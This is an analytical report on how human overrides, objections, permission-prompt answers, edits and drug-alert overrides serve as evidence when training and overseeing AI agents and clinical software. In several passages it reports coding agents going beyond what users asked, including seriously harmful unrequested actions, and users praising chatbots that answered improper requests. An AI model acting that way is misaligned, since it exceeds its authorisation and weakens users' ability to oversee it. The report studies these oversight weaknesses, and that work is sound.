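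Companies also use intervention counts to judge whether an agent has improved. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches a coding agent for misbehaviour, such as repeating the same step, and sends it hints that the engineer doesn't see. In a 15-day trial, engineers with this system intervened 4.2% less often per session than those without it. Nanda and colleagues interpret this as the agent needing less human oversight.

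The system probably helped, since the agent also made fewer failed tool calls. But the count, like miles per disengagement, doesn't reflect how serious each intervention was. It can also rise when the agent behaves well. Nanda and colleagues note that a hint sometimes led the agent to stop and consult the user, which added to the user's turns even though the hint was justified.

### What users say afterwards

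An objection in the next message should reveal more, because the user has to write something. Cursor already treats dissatisfied follow-up messages as a bad sign for Composer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected such messages from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records and publishes their sessions with coding agents. The second version of the dataset, from September 2026, has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 code repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected in the next message after another 45.7%.

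The dataset probably misses some of the worst failures, because the tool never publishes a session if the developer throws away everything the agent did. The volunteers are also early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool.

Baumann and colleagues sort users' objections into three categories. In a correction, the user supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes direction. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverses the work without saying what should replace it. In a failure report, the user says that the result doesn't work. These categories describe the form of an objection, and users can have very different motives for objecting in the same form.

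| Category | With a safety motive | With another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Use the test database, not the live one" | "Actually, let's skip the tests" |
| Rejection | "Undo that", after the agent published a password | "Undo that", after the agent changed a font |
| Failure report | "Anyone can log in without a password now" | "The chart is still blank" |

A failure report comes closest to having a single motive, since it nearly always concerns a fault, though the fault may or may not be dangerous. A rejection is the least informative, because the two users in the table write the same words. Telling their motives apart would require looking at what the agent had just done.

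The instructions for labelling the messages don't count some preference overrides as objections. They treat a request to change a button's colour as routine progress, even though the user may be asking because they disliked the agent's choice. They also treat a change of mind as a correction, so a user who drops a requirement goes into the same category as one whose agent edited the wrong file.

Two people independently labelled 90 messages and agreed on 88.9% of them (a kappa of 0.83), so the categories are fairly clear to a human reader. The language model that labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels on only 67 of 100 messages. A larger model matched 74, but it would have cost much more to run, because each label requires reading the whole session up to that message.

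The chosen model was right 79% of the time when it only had to decide whether a message was an objection. If that error rate holds across the dataset, the true share of turns followed by an objection could be from about 25% to 67%, depending on whether the errors are mostly false objections or missed ones. Baumann and colleagues recommend validating the model's labels before any further use.

Records of interruptions and responses to permission prompts also overlap. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call presented a finished plan, although such calls made up only about 0.1% of all tool calls. Many of these users had probably read the plan and wanted a different one. The log counts these cases as interruptions, but the users were rejecting a proposal before the agent had changed any code.

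### A second way of sorting objections

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, sort objections using a different scheme, which would label some messages differently. They use recorded sessions to build a simulated user that can respond to a different agent doing the same work. To find moments when the real user resisted the agent, they ask a language model whether the user corrected it, rejected its work, interrupted it or redirected it.

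| What the user does | Baumann and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Says the agent edited the wrong file | Correction | Corrected |
| Changes the approach after seeing the agent's work | Correction | Redirected |
| Says the program still crashes | Failure report | Probably corrected |
| Asks a question that doubts the agent's choice | Usually not an objection | Corrected |

The new category for redirection is useful because it separates some changes of plan from mistakes, but it still describes only what the user did. A user might redirect the agent because its approach would expose private data or because another approach would be quicker.

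Kim and colleagues count a refused permission request as a rejection, which can be misleading. In one of their examples, a user asked for a small change to a command-line program. When the agent began to edit the code, the user refused the edit and told it to create a branch first (a separate copy of the project, where changes don't affect the main version). The user objected only to the order of the steps, but a model trained on the refusal alone would learn that the edit itself was bad.

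The simulated user avoids part of this problem because it works from a list of what the real user wanted, with conditions for when each request applies. In the example, the list includes having the change on a new branch. Kim and colleagues tested the method by replaying 89 sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions users had objected to and the other told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them did better in 66.3% of comparisons, based on how many of the user's goals it met and how many messages it needed. Objections therefore contain useful information about what a user wants, even when the reason for them is unknown. However, the method counts every outcome the user didn't object to as accepted.

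Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, go further and label the form, the cause, the damage and the resolution separately. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back, and a second pass to check the evidence for each. The second pass removed almost half of the original candidates. In some of these, the model had marked the agent's behaviour as a problem although the developer hadn't objected to it.

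Two researchers agreed on the form of the problem in 79% of 100 sampled episodes, but on the cause in only 65%. "Cause" here means why the agent went wrong, for example because the request was vague, not why the developer cared. Tang and colleagues left out preferences because they judged that chat logs can't provide reliable evidence of them.

They found that 90.5% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. This suggests that safety corrections are a small minority, but it doesn't establish their share. The model got severity wrong more often than any other label, matching the researchers only 64% of the time. More importantly, a successful safety correction prevents the damage. If the developer in the first example stops the agent before it deletes the customer table, the episode takes only a little effort and looks much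 like a complaint about formatting.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

A log of permission prompts also records when people let the agent continue. Users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Most commands are probably safe and routine, so even an attentive user might approve 97% of them. The higher rejection rate for plans is stronger evidence of carelessness with commands, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A plan describes the agent's approach in ordinary language before the work is done, so rejecting it is an easy way to ask for something different. Many of those rejections are probably preference overrides.

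Prompts for single commands also give users less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval systems and finds that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line, while plans and previews of edits show much more. Even a short command can be impossible to judge from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but allows whatever code is in the file to run. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 31 in which the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect.

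### Testing whether people read the prompts

Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how often people stop a command they should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

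Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses an AI model to decide whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and missed only six that testers refused.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits earlier research, summarized in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. But the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways, such as working faster or on longer tasks. To isolate the effect of repetition, the vendor would have had to randomize the position of the dangerous prompt, and the published description doesn't say whether it did.

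The testers also had little reason to be careful, because they worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk. They may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. A developer working on a company's live database would probably refuse more often. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether particular people are consistently careful or which kinds of danger they notice. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results in an announcement that it was replacing manual approval with its own product.

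Other evidence suggests the problem isn't confined to this test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that went beyond the agent's instructions had explicit human approval.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different tasks from those who don't. The exact catch rate in ordinary work is still unknown, but it would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for a developer to learn much from an approval.

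### Why an approval is weak evidence of safety

To see how little an approval adds, suppose an agent asks permission for 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose also that users approve 97% of the safe commands and refuse the dangerous ones as often as the testers did.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 safe commands | 9,603 | 297 |
| 100 dangerous commands | 86.4 | 13.6 |
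| Share that are dangerous | 0.9% | 4.4% |

A command has a 1% chance of being dangerous before anyone answers the permission prompt, and still has a 0.9% chance after someone approves it. If auto mode allowed every safe command and blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, an allowed command would have about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

A refusal is more informative than an approval because it raises the probability that a command is dangerous more than fourfold. But about 96% of refused commands would still be safe. Users may have refused them because they wanted to create a branch first, preferred another tool or had changed their minds. Among users who have already answered 50 prompts and refuse 5% of dangerous commands, only about 1.7% of refused commands would be dangerous.

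Training on these answers would be risky because each approval would count as an example of acceptable behaviour. The training data would label 86 dangerous commands as acceptable and 14 as unacceptable. A model trained on it could predict what users click very well while learning almost nothing about which commands cause harm.

### When one approval stands for many

A single click can also approve actions that the user never sees. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands, and 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The agent may then run hundreds of commands based on one decision, which the user may have made just to stop the prompts.

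Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. Participants' answers depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Someone may therefore approve a deletion in a test folder and refuse the same command on a shared server. The researchers recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect only fatigue. They also suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

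Automated checks can also misjudge what a user has approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. These came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history, and approval of one action doesn't cover the next similar one.

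The test set is small because each case needed an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to notice and label it. Employees' refusals helped Anthropic find these cases, but someone still had to separate them from refusals made for other reasons.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who keep this setting no longer see a prompt for each action. Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and Claude may also ask the user directly after a block. The remaining prompts should therefore involve riskier commands than before. If users now refuse a larger share of them, the cause may be this change in which prompts appear, rather than a worse agent or more careful users.

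## User edits and corrections to chatbot answers

When someone edits a chatbot's draft, the log holds the original and the edited version, as it does for a modified code suggestion, but not the reason for the change. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to draft a message to a patient and then edits it. Fixing a dangerous dose would be a safety correction, and fixing the day of an appointment would be an error correction. Rewriting a greeting that was already fine would be a preference override, and deleting two paragraphs because there is no time to check them would be a convenience override.

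### Three ways to learn from an edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to train a language model on such a log. Each entry has a context x (the request and anything else the model can see), the model's response y and the user's edited version y′. If the user changes nothing, y′ is the same as y. After training on the log, the model answers new requests for T rounds. A user edits each response, which gives a cost:

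c = Δ(y, y′)

Δ is the edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements of words or word pieces needed to turn y into y′. The aim is to minimize the total edit distance over the T rounds. An unedited response adds 0 to the total.

In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in context x, and π_ref is the model before training.

- **Copying.** The developer trains the model to write the edited text, by maximizing the average of log π(y′ | x).
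- **Pairing.** The developer treats y and y′ as a preference pair, with y′ as the better one, and trains on it by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO maximizes the average of log σ(β · [log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]).
- **Cost.** The developer trains a second model, f, to predict the edit cost of a response, then minimizes the average of f(x, y) + β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The second term keeps the new model close to the old one.

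The main theoretical result concerns when each method works. It relies on an assumption about users. If q(y′ | x, y) is the chance that a user turns y into y′, then

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here π\* is the ideal model, the one with the best balance between low edit costs and staying close to π_ref. The equation means that users tend to edit towards responses that π\* favours. Misra and colleagues also assume that a user who edits any draft has at least a probability γ of producing the best response in one go. They then prove that copying falls short of the ideal by at most

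ε + O((1 − γ) · D)

where D is the distance between the original model and the ideal one. More data shrinks ε but not the second term. If users fix everything when they edit, γ is close to 1 and copying works well. If they fix only the worst part, copying also teaches the model the faults they left in.

Pairing has no such leftover term, but it needs more data when the log covers few of the responses that the model has to tell apart. Training on edit cost works best when that cost is easy to predict and the original model already gives the ideal responses a reasonable probability.

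### Tests with simulated users

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a system that learns users' preferences from their edits without changing the model itself. CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference behind each edit in words, such as "bullet points". When a similar request arrives, it adds the relevant descriptions to the prompt. Over 200 rounds per task, the best versions of CIPHER reduced edit distance by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning.

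GPT-4 simulated the user in these tests. It was given a list of style preferences for each type of document and made no edits if a response already matched them. Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives every edit, so the simulation included no reason to correct factual errors. They also asked three people to edit some of the summaries but told them which preference to apply, so the reason for each edit was known only because the researchers had supplied it.

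Misra and colleagues used the same two tasks and also simulated every user. One language model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and another (Qwen 3 32B) edited them. A thorough user applied every preference on the list, while a partial user applied a random selection of them. The test user was always thorough. The table gives the average edit distance in the test, divided by response length, so lower is better.

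| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairing | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copying and pairing together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying improved the summaries a great deal after thorough edits and hardly at all after partial ones, as the theory predicts. Pairing depended less on how thorough the edits were, but it made one set of summaries worse than they were without training. This may be partly because the models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The last method keeps several trained models and increasingly uses whichever has the lowest edit cost. It was close to the best method, or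 was the best, in every column.

Misra and colleagues analysed training on cost but didn't run it, because it was hard to implement. The simulated users edited only to suit style and format preferences, so the experiments can't show how any of the methods would treat a dangerous mistake.

### A wrong dose and a long greeting

Suppose the chatbot's draft tells a patient to take 500 mg of a drug, and the nurse changes this to 50 mg, replacing one word. In another message, the nurse restyles the greeting, changing forty words. The edit distances are 1 and 40, so the safety correction gets one fortieth of the weight of the greeting change. Dividing by the length of the response, as Misra and colleagues do, doesn't change this ratio if the two messages are equally long.

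If a developer trained on this cost, a model that got every dose wrong would score the same as one that got the greeting wrong in one message out of 40. The effect on the model's behaviour could be even more lopsided, because the ideal model in the theory is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β)

where c(x, y) is the expected edit cost of y. Suppose the original model writes the wrong dose half the time and the disliked greeting half the time, users always fix both, and β is 10. The ideal model would write the disliked greeting only 1.8% of the time, but it would still write the wrong dose 47.5% of the time.

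CIPHER could miss the correction. When the edit distance is at or below a set tolerance, the system records that the preference it had just used was correct. With a tolerance of one word, it would count the message with the wrong dose as a success.

Training the model to copy the edited text reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. The loss is the sum of −log(p) over every word in that text, where p is the probability the model gave the word. If the model gave "50" a probability of 2% and each of the forty new greeting words 30%, the dose would add 3.9 to the loss and the greeting would add 48.

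| Method | Weight of the dose correction | Weight of the greeting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 40 | 1 to 40 |
| Copying | 3.9 | 48 | 1 to 12 |
| Pairing | 1 pair | 1 pair | 1 to 1 |

Pairing avoids the one-fortieth weight because each edited message makes one pair, however many words changed. The words before the dose are the same in both versions and cancel out in the DPO formula, so training concentrates on the choice between "50" and "500". But a greeting edit and a dose correction then count equally, so if the log holds forty greeting edits for every dose correction, the greeting edits will still dominate training.

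The problem also occurs when the nurse makes both changes in one message. The log then yields a single pair, which the model can fit almost entirely by adopting the new greeting. A developer could split the edit into one pair for each change, but would need a separate safety label to give the dose more weight than the greeting.

Pairing protects the patient here only because the theory is wrong about how people correct doses. Under its assumption about users, pairing has the same ideal model as training on cost, so it shouldn't help at all. With β at 10, that assumption implies that when people change one dose to the other, 52.5% change 500 to 50 and 47.5% change 50 to 500. Nurses who know the right dose would nearly always change 500 to 50, and DPO would learn from those pairs that 50 is much better.

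Misra and colleagues also use edit distance to score every method, and their switching method uses it to choose among the trained models. The system would therefore tend to pick the model with the best greetings, even if another model had learned the right doses.

### Corrections made in conversation

People also correct a chatbot by replying to it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such replies in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat holds conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers.

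The researchers labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Their broad definition of feedback includes praise, complaints with or without a correction, requests for clarification, and rephrased requests. Praise was rare. As with coding agents, these categories describe what the user wrote and not why, so "make it 50 mg" and "make it shorter" could both count as corrections.

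Liu and colleagues then used a language model to find feedback in a much larger sample and measured how toxic the users' earlier prompts were. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read some of them and found users praising the model for answering improper requests that it could have refused. In these cases, praise indicates that a safeguard failed, and training on it would reward the model for answering such requests.

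The difference was small, and the detector was unreliable. On the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. But the examples of praise for harmful answers don't depend on the detector's accuracy, and they are enough to show that rewarding praise isn't always safe.

To test feedback as training data, Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, replace answers that users had complained about. It wrote one set of replacements from the original request alone and another from both the request and the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

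| Model and source of data | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

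### Whether automated judges miss the benefit

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback is useful and that the usual way of measuring it is at fault. They planted small errors in a strong model's answers to 500 hard prompts, producing 2,000 flawed answers. For one type of error, they removed a crucial detail. For example, a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts would delete every account, so a change of a few words would have serious consequences, as with the wrong dose.

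A large and a small model then revised each flawed answer, once with simulated feedback explaining the fix and once without. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 cases of real feedback from conversations. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which revision was better. The last column covers the cases where only the revision with feedback solved the problem, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

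| Reviser and data | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Judge chose the solved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Small model, planted errors | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Large model, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small model, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 54% |

When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the flawed one at least 96% of the time. But revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, and the judge often seems to have favored these over the one correction that mattered. Edit distance has a similar weakness.

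The small model also fixed more of the planted errors when the feedback was more detailed. It fixed about 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. An override log that records only a thumbs-down therefore misses much of the useful information the user could have given.

The results with real feedback are weaker evidence. The test for a solved problem checks whether the revision did what the user asked, and users can be wrong. If a patient wrongly insisted that 500 mg was correct, changing the dose back would count as a success. The automated check also agreed poorly with human reviewers on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). So some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be cases where the revision wasn't better.

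A biased judge could explain part of Liu and colleagues' results. In their direct comparisons on LMSYS, a reward model preferred the replacement written with the complaint only 48% of the time, even when given the complaint. But judge bias doesn't easily explain why the complaints helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded both with the same instructions.

The choice of feedback is a more likely cause. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Feedback like this suits one user but not everyone who asks the same question. They used a model to remove it and kept 47.9% of the cases. Liu and colleagues kept complaints of every kind and trained a model to answer the first request as if it already knew about the later complaint. Such a model might give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta.

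The two studies are therefore compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide good evidence that feedback helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but they didn't train any models. Liu and colleagues did train models, and their results suggest that training on unfiltered feedback can make a model worse for other people. A useful next experiment would be to train a model on the filtered feedback and test it for specific known errors instead of asking a judge which answer is better. The filtered feedback would still mix safety problems with factual errors and missing information, because the filter treats them all as relevant.

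### Training on dissatisfaction alone

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model on user complaints without needing a person or a stronger model to supply a better answer. They start from almost 89,000 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for user satisfaction and dissatisfaction. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Both shares are far lower than those Liu and colleagues found, probably because the two teams defined and detected feedback differently.

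DRIFT first trains on 491 cases where a user disliked one answer and liked its replacement. For each of the other complaints, the current model writes a new answer from the conversation, the complaint and an instruction to improve. The disliked answer and the new one form a preference pair for DPO, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

After two rounds on the full data, a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.1 to 58.3. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Correcting for answer length reduces that gain from 9 points to 3, so much of it may come from longer answers. SPIN, a method that uses the answers people liked as the preferred answer in each pair, made both models worse.

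It isn't clear that the users' dissatisfaction produced the gains. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint and the instruction from the model, the smaller one still reached 51.0 on WildBench. They also got similar improvements from a synthetic dataset in which GPT-4, not users, had scored the rejected answers. The model may just have learned to avoid answers typical of weaker models. Using randomly chosen WildChat answers as the rejected ones would show how much the complaints add.

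Wang and colleagues also checked whether training on complaints made the model less safe, since users may complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. The model's toxicity and its resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards barely changed. These results are reassuring, but neither test would detect a factual error such as a wrong dose.

DRIFT could easily leave such a mistake in place. If a patient complained about the message with the wrong dose, DRIFT would treat the new answer as the preferred one in the pair without anyone checking it. That answer might have a warmer greeting but still list 500 mg, and the model would then learn to prefer the greeting. If a nurse edited the message instead, the preferred answer would at least contain the right dose.

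## Doctors' reasons for overriding drug alerts

Hospitals can compare an override with the patient's record, which sometimes shows whether the doctor had a good reason and whether the stated reason was true. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a possible danger. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often by choosing a coded reason from a short list.

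Here the software checks the human, so the override itself can be dangerous. Suppose a doctor orders verapamil for a patient listed as taking digoxin, another heart drug, and an alert warns against combining them. Overriding the alert is a safety correction if the patient would be harmed without verapamil, and an error correction if the patient stopped taking digoxin months ago. It is a preference override if another drug would work as well, and a convenience override if the doctor clicks past the alert to save time.

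Researchers can ask whether the alert was right, whether the override was justified and whether the stated reason was true, and the answers can differ. If a doctor chooses "will monitor as recommended" but never orders a blood test, the stated reason is false. The alert may still be right, because the drugs interact, and the override may be justified, because the patient needs both drugs.

### Checking the reasons against patients' records

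*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug-interaction alerts at 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It covered alerts about interactions likely to cause serious injury, which prescribers could override only by giving a reason. Over three years, prescribers overrode 60% of these alerts. The hospitals had already removed many unimportant alerts, so false alarms probably explain fewer of these overrides than they would elsewhere.

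The researchers took the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and randomly picked eight overrides from each, 496 in all. Half of the 62 were staff physicians, and the others included nurses, trainee doctors and medical assistants. The prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% of the overrides, "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9%, "patient has already tolerated combination" for 15.7% and "other" for 19.7%. Anyone who chose "other" was supposed to explain why, but prescribers typed an explanation for only 3.6% of the overrides.

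A physician and a pharmacist first judged whether each override was appropriate, mainly by looking up the drug pair in reference databases. For example, they rejected overrides for sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, but accepted those for eye drops and skin creams. They judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, meaning that the combination increased the patient's risk, whether or not harm followed.

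A pharmacist then read the records for the other 338 to see whether the prescribers had done what they said. A physician independently checked 80 of these and agreed closely with the pharmacist (kappa = 0.84).

| Stated reason | Overrides checked | What the records supported |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | The prescriber ordered the test in time in 36% |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The prescriber adjusted or monitored the dose in 60% |
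| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | The patient had taken the newer drug for long enough in 81% |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | The notes contained a possible reason in 88% |

A promise to monitor the patient was the most common reason for overriding an alert, and the least reliable. Prescribers gave it in 218 overrides. The reviewers judged 97 of these inappropriate because of the drugs involved and found no timely test for another 78. The remaining 43, about 20%, were both appropriate and followed by the promised test.

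When a promised test is missing, the prescriber may have meant to order it and forgotten, or another clinic may have done it. But Slight and colleagues also suspect that some prescribers chose a reason at random to get past the screen, as some Tesla drivers do. The high figure for "other" needs some caution too, because any plausible explanation in the notes counted, whereas a promise to monitor counted only if a particular test was done by a deadline.

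The stated reason also seems to have affected whether an override counted as appropriate. The pharmacist read records only for overrides that had passed the first stage, and these included every override marked "already tolerated" and every unexplained "other". So none of those 158 overrides failed on the drugs alone, while 97 of the 218 promises to monitor did. A prescriber who chose "other" and typed nothing had a better chance of passing than one who promised a blood test. (These 158 are not the 158 inappropriate overrides. The two totals happen to match.)

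Senior staff didn't give more reliable reasons. Staff physicians did what they had said they would do in 67 of 143 appropriate overrides, and medical assistants did so in 33 of 34. The assistants may have been following a doctor's instructions, but the result still counts against giving experienced clinicians' overrides more weight in training.

### What counts as a justified override

*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs and doses that may be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. It covered the same 36 practices and three years, but its reviewers looked more closely at each patient. They checked how kidney function had changed over six months, whether evidence supported the doctor's stated reason, and whether the patient had already tried a substitute.

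Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 kidney alerts. The reviewers judged 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. The prescribers' most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but the reviewers sometimes struggled to find evidence of this. They judged about a third of the overrides with that reason appropriate.

The reviewers agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93), partly because the team had revised its criteria until people agreed on over 90% of test cases. This shows that the reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but other reasonable criteria might have given a different result. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists another study of kidney alerts from the same hospital network and years. The reviewers in that study also agreed well (a kappa of 0.89), but they judged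 only 12% of the overrides appropriate. The two teams sampled different overrides, which may explain part of the difference.

Across the 23 studies in this review, prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. These ranges cover very different types of alert. For drug allergies, at least 63.4% of overrides were appropriate in every study that judged them, while for drug interactions the share ranged from 0% to 95%. An override rate is therefore little help in judging whether the doctors were right.

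A doctor's override rate doesn't identify carelessness very well. Cho and colleagues judged 28.4% of overrides appropriate among the most frequent overriders and 31.6% among the rest. However, the rest still overrode 78.9% of their alerts, so the study didn't compare frequent overriders with people who rarely override.

Most of these studies don't judge the alert separately from the override. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) judged the two separately for 307 overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. They counted an alert as right if it followed its own rule, then asked whether the doctor was right to override it for that patient.

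| Type of alert | Alert followed its rule | Override was appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Egg allergy | 100% | 95% |
| Dose range | 61% | 89% |
| New drug allergy | 86% | 43% |

Each row covers only 36 to 40 alerts, but the egg-allergy result shows why the questions need separate answers. Every egg-allergy alert followed its rule, and doctors were still right to override nearly all of them. Engineers who treated those overrides as reports of broken software would find nothing to repair, although they might decide that the rule was too broad.

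Following a rule is also a low standard for an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, an alert had to suit the patient's condition and help the physician, and only 7.3% did. The study selected alerts that physicians often overrode, so the figure would probably be higher for alerts in general. Many physicians who appeared to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again. The study counted a reorder within 48 hours as an override, but a log that ends when the physician cancels the order would wrongly record it as agreement.

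### Menus that explain little and comments that find faults

Hospitals offer doctors different lists of override reasons, which makes their logs hard to combine. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 distinct reasons across ten American sites, each of which offered between 3 and 100. Many of the reasons were unrelated to drug interactions.

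Even a menu of relevant reasons may reveal little about why doctors override alerts. At the Saudi hospitals, doctors chose "physician approved override" for 43% of overrides, which shows only that a physician overrode the alert. They selected no reason for another 38%. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

Free text was much more useful in *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018). The study began after a student at Partners HealthCare, the network that includes the two Harvard hospitals, noticed how angry some override comments were. The researchers collected 36,369 comments on 120 alert rules, some of which recommended treatments or tests. They read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic.

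Investigators found 62 broken rules and another 13 that needed improvement. One rule kept recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who already took one. A doctor had typed "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", and the investigators found that the software filed carvedilol under a class that the rule didn't check. Another rule warned of low potassium when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Fixing this rule cut its weekly alerts from 977 to 474.

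"Broken" meant that a rule had misfired at least once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But these comments showed that doctors were correcting errors in the alerts, which a coded reason would probably have hidden. A doctor who chose "will monitor" when the potassium alert misfired would have dismissed it without reporting the fault.

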